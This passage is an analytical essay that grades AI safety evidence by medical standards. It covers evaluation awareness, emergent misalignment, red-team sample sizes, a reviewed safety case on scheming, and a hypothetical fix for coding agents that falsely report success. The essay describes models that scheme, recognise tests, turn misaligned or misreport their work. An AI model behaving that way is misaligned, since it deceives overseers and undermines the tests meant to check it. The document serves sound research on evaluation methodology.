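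Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds, the software that companies build around a model to help it carry out tasks. One scaffold split each question into parts and gave them to separate copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average of those two changes is an increase of only 1 point.

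Gringras registered the main study in advance and scored 60,112 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. However, Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, and Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

### Tests that differ from real use

Indirectness may be the most common weakness in AI safety evidence. The model studied may differ from the models in use, and *Chasing Shadows* (2025) calls drawing conclusions from such a model the "surrogate fallacy". A model can also change while keeping the same name. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes a failed attempt to reproduce a software engineering result, in which the researchers suspected that a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo needed different prompts.

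The test questions may also differ from those that matter. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three fixes for emergent misalignment, including diluting the insecure code in the training data with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of standard test questions. The share rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers asked for the answers as Python code, which resembled the training examples.

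Another fix was inoculation prompting, which Anthropic uses in training Claude. It also passed the standard tests, but harmless instructions worded like the one used in training brought the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. Training conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A company that ran only the standard tests could therefore get precise, repeatable results and still miss the failure.

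When Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points. Part of the gap comes from scoring the two forms differently, but most users don't give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, so multiple-choice results may not reflect ordinary use.

A model may also recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. A test that worked on an older model may therefore be less reliable on a newer one.

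A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much the same anyway. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. To decide how far to lower the evidence's rating, a rater needs to know how much recognition changes behaviour in that test.

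Studies of systems in ordinary use would avoid much of this indirectness, but few exist. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for risks that matter after release, including misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine and finance. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities' covered any of these risks.

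Those percentages are rough, because a paper that mentions hospitals may not have studied one, and the data end in March 2025. Strauss and colleagues also used AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with systems already in use. Companies hold the records of how people use their models but have commercial and legal reasons not to publish findings from them, and university researchers rarely get access.

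### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Imprecision matters especially in AI safety because researchers often need to show that something doesn't happen. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model give dangerous help, each attempt is independent of the others, and the model never does. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

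p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true failure rate could therefore be almost 1 percent, or about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. It could also be zero, but a company that could tolerate only 100 failures has not shown that its model is safe enough. When no trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out more than 100 failures in a million uses would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

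*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) used this kind of calculation to set out which claims a test can support. The table shows the results for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
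| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough to test for 1 in 1,000. The suites are therefore almost useless for finding rare catastrophic failures, though they can find common ones.

A clean result can also be measured by how much it should change someone's mind. If a company considers a failure rate of 1 in 100 dangerous and 1 in 200 acceptable, finding no failures in 520 prompts should multiply its odds in favour of the acceptable rate by about 14. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

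Kaur adds that when failures are fairly common, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would fail about five times in 520, so even one failure in 520 favours the safer rate.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the eight suites, that chance would range from 15 to 59 percent.

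Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so their analysis has to allow for the same design effect as hospital trials. If 300 prompts are in families of ten with an intracluster correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 158 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose an expert team succeeds in 90 percent of its campaigns against a dangerous model and 10 percent against an acceptable one. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If a dangerous model gives an unsafe response to 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without an unsafe response to shift the odds as much. The team can claim this only if it has measured its success rate on a model known to be dangerous,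 and Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports such a measurement. If a team makes 100 attempts that each build on the last, they count as a single trial.

Kaur's failure rates are assumptions, and two of the eight suites measure something other than harmful answers, such as needless refusals. The mathematics is decades old and hard to dispute, but its main limit is that it accounts only for the number of trials. If the test questions are unlike those that real users ask, even a million answers without a failure set no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

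### Results that stay unpublished

Publication bias is the hardest of the five to detect. In medicine, researchers found the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of every trial. Gringras describes registering a study in advance as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, so most safety questions have no such list to check. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because such papers attract few citations and take time away from other work.

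Companies may also keep useful findings to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons. An overall decline doesn't prove that unfavourable papers are missing, but it does make a review of the published work less complete.

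Selective reporting can also happen within a paper, though GRADE counts that as risk of bias. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the headline figure of 20 percent misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions registered in advance, the effect was still present, but the figure was 6 percent.

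### Randomised trials with people

Researchers can't answer some safety questions by testing a model alone. To learn whether a chatbot helps a novice with a dangerous task, they have to run a human uplift trial, which the STREAM reporting checklist doesn't cover.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) fills part of the gap with 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The guidelines are grouped under five principles: a trial should measure the skill that matters, show that access to the AI caused the difference, state which people and settings the result applies to, support its claims statistically, and let others check the work.

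Existing guidelines for medical trials are written for treatments that stay the same throughout. An AI company may update its model halfway through a trial, so that early and late participants use different products. People in the control group may use another chatbot at home, which hides part of the effect. The new guidelines therefore recommend that researchers keep the model version constant and monitor which chatbots participants use.

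Setting the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims makes false alarms rarer, but a trial then needs about 70 percent more participants to keep the same 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. Recruiting them takes time, and the company may replace the version being tested before the trial ends. A trial designed to reduce bias and the role of chance can therefore provide more indirect evidence about the version in use.

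### An outside review of a safety case

Developers often have to combine many tests into one argument. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. It claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation, then reported tests in which Gemini showed neither.

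*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false, and rated it on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

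| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the specific situational behaviour tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The difference between the moderate and weak ratings is mostly due to what GRADE calls indirectness. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one puzzle, in which the model had to realise that it needed to edit a settings file. A model could fail all nine because it was bad at using the tools. The tests also mostly covered single sessions, whereas a model working inside Google might pick up information about its situation over many sessions.

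The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results were "not directly useful". Formal weighing requires estimating how likely each test result would be if the claim were false, and those estimates were largely guesses. The tests also overlapped, so multiplying their effects would have counted the same evidence several times. Above all, the main dispute was over whether the tests measured the right abilities, which no calculation from the scores could settle.

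The reviewers made more progress by challenging the argument itself. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Nobody had hidden anything, which suggests that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a company named RobotCorp that cites the weak support for the broad claims and replaces the undefined term with a numerical threshold.

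The review judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, but it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to make that decision or only as research. The company had published enough detail for outsiders to find the faults, which few developers have done.

### Grading a hypothetical fix

This invented example shows how a panel might grade one training fix from start to finish. AI agents sometimes claim to have finished a task when they haven't, and a company has a new training method that might prevent it. The panel asks whether, for current models working as coding agents (population), adding the method (intervention) leads to fewer false reports of success (outcome) than the usual training (comparison). It decides that a drop of 20 false reports per 1,000 tasks would be worth having.

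Researchers train two copies of each of three models, choosing at random which copy gets the fix, and give every copy 1,000 tasks.

| Model | False reports without the fix | With the fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 90 fewer |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer |
| C | 80 | 75 | 5 fewer |

The panel then goes through the five reasons.

| Step | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised experiment | High |
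| Risk of bias | An outside team graded the reports without knowing which copies had the fix | High |
| Inconsistency | The fix barely worked on Model C, and nobody can explain why | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The tasks took minutes, while real agents work for hours, and all three models are a generation old | Low |
| Imprecision | The interval is wide, but because of the disagreement already counted | Low |
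| Publication bias | The researchers registered the study and published every run | Low |

On average, the fix prevented 52 false reports per 1,000 tasks. If the panel treats the three models as a sample of all models, the 95 percent interval runs from 159 fewer false reports to 55 more. Giving each copy another 1,000 tasks would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three models. The panel doesn't lower the rating again for the wide interval, since that would count the disagreement between the models' results twice.

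The panel makes a conditional recommendation with low certainty: companies should consider the fix if it is cheap and doesn't make the model worse at coding. The effect on coding needs a separate rating. Companies should also test the fix on their own model first and keep checking the agents' work. If the developer had graded the reports itself, knowing which copies had the fix, the panel could have lowered the certainty to very low.

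### A subject that keeps changing

The most serious objection to grading AI safety evidence this way is that medical grades rely on a stable subject. Human bodies change little between a trial and the next edition of a guideline, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. Researchers repeating an earlier study for *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) had to finish their runs on one Claude model before Anthropic retired it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about safety cases, which come from industries where a certified system stays much the same until the next planned change. A business that builds on another company's AI model may not be told when the model changes.

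A strict rater would therefore have to mark down every finding for indirectness whenever a new model came out. Soon nearly all the evidence would be rated low or very low, and the ratings would no longer help anyone choose between safety measures.

One reply is to grade the evidence for the mechanism and re-test the details on each model. Doctors treat infections in a similar way. Trials show that an antibiotic kills a kind of bacterium, and a laboratory can check whether it still works on a given patient's strain.

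Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the models that developed emergent misalignment, it appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs with the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. But the last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for one model it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. A panel could therefore give a fairly good rating to the claim that the misalignment appears late, while telling companies to find the stopping point separately for each run.

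The reply is weaker where the re-test is unreliable. Newer models are better at recognising tests. The early-stopping results also came from standard questions, and Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe on questions of that kind too. Re-testing also has to be practical. A company can run 300 trials on every new model to catch a failure that happens once in 100 uses, but it would need about 300,000 trials each time to catch one that happens once in 100,000.

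## Arguments about when a finding should become a rule

A medical panel would give much AI safety evidence a low rating, yet companies and legislators still have to decide whether to write rules based on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench a measure that doesn't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

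Several AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, although nobody had shown that the danger was real.

### How much evidence to demand

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily to a response. Bommasani and colleagues have since added that AI lacks mature ways to decide whether evidence is credible and to synthesise conflicting studies. Medicine has GRADE and systematic reviews for this.

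Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before making a rule can keep that evidence from ever becoming available. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes sent users threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

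Some risks also leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. These examples are a reason to consider the motives behind such calls, but in all of them the danger turned out to be real. Casper and colleagues don't count the times regulators waited and a feared harm never appeared, so these examples don't show how often waiting is a mistake. They also criticise five of the 2024 article's 17 authors for not disclosing their ties to industry. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

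Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making companies report information.

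They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one. They also want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers. Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason to write down as little as possible, since lawyers can use an engineer's email about a danger against the company.

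The two sides now agree on more than their exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. California's recent legislation is consistent with these shared positions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The later SB 53 mostly regulates process, requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

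Casper and colleagues may underestimate the downsides of process rules. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is fair for a rule that requires developers to register a model. An independent risk assessment takes far more work, and if it relies on poor tests, it can reassure the public about a dangerous model.

### When speed is worth the risk

Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues (2022) ask a similar question about treatments in *FAST*, which proposes a framework for studying how quickly practices reach patients. They see a case for moving quickly during health and social crises, when services need to prepare for problems in advance, and when delay prolongs unequal care. They also see a case for going slowly, because people need enough evidence to introduce a practice safely and successfully.

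In a talk on the framework, Proctor (2022) used projections for COVID-19 restrictions to show how delay can increase deaths. Introducing the restrictions a week later would have raised deaths from 482 to 1,304, and two weeks later to 3,292. Deaths climb this steeply because infections multiply, so the example is a poor guide to harms that build up at a steady rate.

The framework lists influences on speed, such as the cost of a practice, the certainty of the evidence, adopters' tolerance of risk, and whether there is an emergency. It can help explain why one practice spreads faster than another, but it doesn't show how fast a practice should spread, a question Proctor left open at the end of the talk. According to the definition quoted in *Enhancing Impact*, Proctor and colleagues also measure speed starting from a synthesised recommendation such as a guideline, which AI safety rarely has.

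*Implementation Science for Managers and Healthcare Organizations Responding to Emergencies*, a study of health managers in Stockholm during the pandemic, uses the idea of "proportionate evidence", meaning that the evidence managers require should depend on a change's potential for harm, its likely benefit, and how easy and cheap it is to make. For instance, a hospital doesn't need to wait for a trial before asking staff to read back telephone orders, because the practice is unlikely to hurt anyone and may prevent mistakes.

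### A simple decision rule

A rule-maker can apply the same idea with a little arithmetic. Suppose a government or company can codify a finding now or wait T months for a better study, and that:

- p is the probability that the finding is correct
- H is the harm the rule would prevent each month if the finding is correct, minus the cost of following it
- C is the monthly cost of following the rule if the finding is wrong
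- D is the number of months needed to discover the error and remove the rule
- R is the one-off cost of reversing it.

expected harm of waiting = p × H × T

expected harm of codifying an error = (1 − p) × (C × D + R)

If the first figure is larger, the rule-maker should adopt the rule now. The table applies this test to two examples, using invented inputs. One is an easy-to-follow company rule that requires testers to check a sandbox's connections before every evaluation. The other is a burdensome law that requires every developer to use one particular training method.

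| | Sandbox check | Required training method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the finding is correct (p) | 30% | 60% |
| Net harm prevented per month (H) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Wait for a better study (T) | 12 months | 12 months |
| Monthly cost if wrong (C) | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Time to remove an error (D) | 18 months | 48 months |
| Cost of reversal (R) | $10,000 | $20 million |
| Expected harm of waiting | $360,000 | $7.2 million |
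| Expected harm of codifying an error | $70,000 | $46.4 million |
| Better choice | Codify now | Wait |
| Probability needed to codify now | 8% | 91% |

The company should adopt the sandbox check even though the finding behind it is probably wrong, but the legislature should wait before requiring the training method, although it probably works.

Rule-makers should plan for reversals, because in three reviews of medical journals, 13 to 40 percent of the studies that tested an established practice contradicted it. If the training law expired after 12 months unless legislators renewed it, the probability needed to justify passing it now would fall from 91 to 79 percent.

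The result depends heavily on H, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the training method would prevent $50 million of harm a month instead of $1 million, legislators should pass the law even if the finding had only a 16 percent chance of being correct. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. The arithmetic can't settle whether such estimates are meaningful, but it shows that people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about the law because they estimate H differently.

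The formula also assumes that somebody will run the better study. If nobody does, the harm of waiting keeps growing and the rule-maker learns nothing, which strengthens the case for reporting rules. In the training example, a reporting rule that produced the answer in six months instead of 12 would halve the expected harm of waiting and so be worth up to $3.6 million.

### How delay makes a rule stale

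A rule that takes too long to write may be out of date when it takes effect. Nobody has measured how long AI safety guidance stays valid, so any calculation has to assume a half-life, the time after which half of the guidance is out of date. With an assumed half-life of two years and a constant rate of decay, the share still valid after t years is:

share still valid = 0.5^(t/2)

A European harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average. If guidance had a half-life of two years, only about 12 percent of the guidance available at the start would still be valid at the end (0.5^(6.1/2) ≈ 0.12). The table compares this with other lags and half-lives. The last column uses a half-life of 5.8 years, the time after which half of the American medical guidelines in Shekelle and colleagues' study were out of date.

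| Time from finding to rule | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 2 years | Half-life of 5.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, a quick change to a company procedure | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 9 months, as for drafting the EU code of practice | 59% | 77% | 91% |
| 41 months, as for EN 18286 | 9% | 31% | 66% |
| 6.1 years, the average harmonised standard | 1% | 12% | 48% |

These figures are too pessimistic for a committee that keeps adding new findings to its draft. They also combine all kinds of guidance, although some kinds last much longer than others. Some laws, for example, apply to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a capable model may fall below the threshold. A duty to test models and publish the results would last longer. Legislators could put that duty in the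 law and leave the choice of tests to a code that experts revise every few months.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A great many doctors have to change their habits before half of eligible patients receive a practice, the threshold in Balas and Boren's estimate. AI has only a dozen or so frontier developers, which should shorten the lag from publication to widespread adoption.

Having few adopters may help less if nobody is clearly responsible for the change. In *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis*, Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey (2026) applied the FAST framework to two kinds of care for children with multiple sclerosis. New drugs received American approval an average of 1.13 years after their trials were published, and doctors were using them widely within five years of approval. Programmes to prepare teenagers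 for adult clinics spread slowly, even though guidelines recommended them.

Gambrah-Lyles and colleagues point out that one neurologist can decide to prescribe a drug, whereas nobody is clearly responsible for the move to adult care. Drugs also have quick, visible effects and insurers pay for them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having one person in charge. Still, an AI company would probably adopt a new test faster if one person had the authority to order it.

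Many hospitals, banks and schools rely on the same few AI models, so if every developer quickly adopts a faulty safeguard, the fault reaches all of these users at once. In medicine, hospitals that are slow to adopt a new guideline at least provide a comparison with those that have adopted it.

AI researchers often work for the company that will use their findings, which shortens the time from discovery to first use, as it probably did for inoculation prompting at Anthropic. But colleagues who share an employer and a release date are poor substitutes for independent reviewers. Outsiders should repeat the work before a finding becomes a rule for the whole industry, and this should lengthen the time between discovery and rule.

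When companies keep safety findings secret for commercial reasons, everyone else takes longer to adopt them. Outsiders can seldom recover the missing details by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even when secrecy is justified, a company can usually describe a failure without revealing details that would help an attacker.

Competition can speed up adoption of a method that also makes models more popular, such as learning from human preferences, and slow adoption of a test that only delays a release. Pharmaceutical companies compete too, but a regulator holds all of them to the same requirement for trials.

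AI products change so quickly that rule-makers have a good reason to accept weaker evidence and turn findings into rules sooner. Medicine has done this in an emergency. Hanney and colleagues cite research showing that HIV drugs had the shortest development times, because the American regulator let companies apply for approval of almost all of them without finishing large trials. Patients were demanding the drugs, and each could decide whether to take one. The public has no such choice about an AI model that a company releases after relying on a faulty test, so the HIV precedent supports adding a safeguard early more than it supports removing one early.

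### Whether safety findings slow only careful companies

Some people who favour regulation argue that safety research can backfire when companies are free to ignore it. A company with a more capable model can build the next one faster, because the model helps with research and attracts investors. New safeguards take time and computing power, so each finding slows only the careful companies that adopt it, until a reckless company takes the lead. These advocates conclude that safety researchers need laws that make every company adopt their findings.

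Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which companies copy published safety methods and compete for staff who care about safety. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

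Amodei is a chief executive with a stake in the theory, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed what they did. Companies can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. Safety frameworks spread to a dozen companies in little more than two years, but four leading developers, including Anthropic, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The argument also assumes that safety measures take a lot of resources. Inoculation prompting and sandbox checks take few, so a careful company can adopt them without falling behind. So far, more cautious companies have not lost ground in capability as the argument predicts. The three companies that scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index all build some of the most capable models. They can also afford more safety staff than smaller companies, so their position doesn't prove that safety requires no trade-offs.

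Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks tests a more burdensome measure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

The actual setback may be much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecasting group's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. If that is roughly right, the delay did little to slow Anthropic, but it also gave the rest of the world little extra time to prepare.

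The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for expensive measures, which a careful company can least afford to adopt alone. But a mistaken rule also does the most damage when the measure is expensive. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by choosing a measure that is easy to undo. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. If this proved to be a mistake, a government could end the waiting period without anyone having to retrain a model.

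Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.
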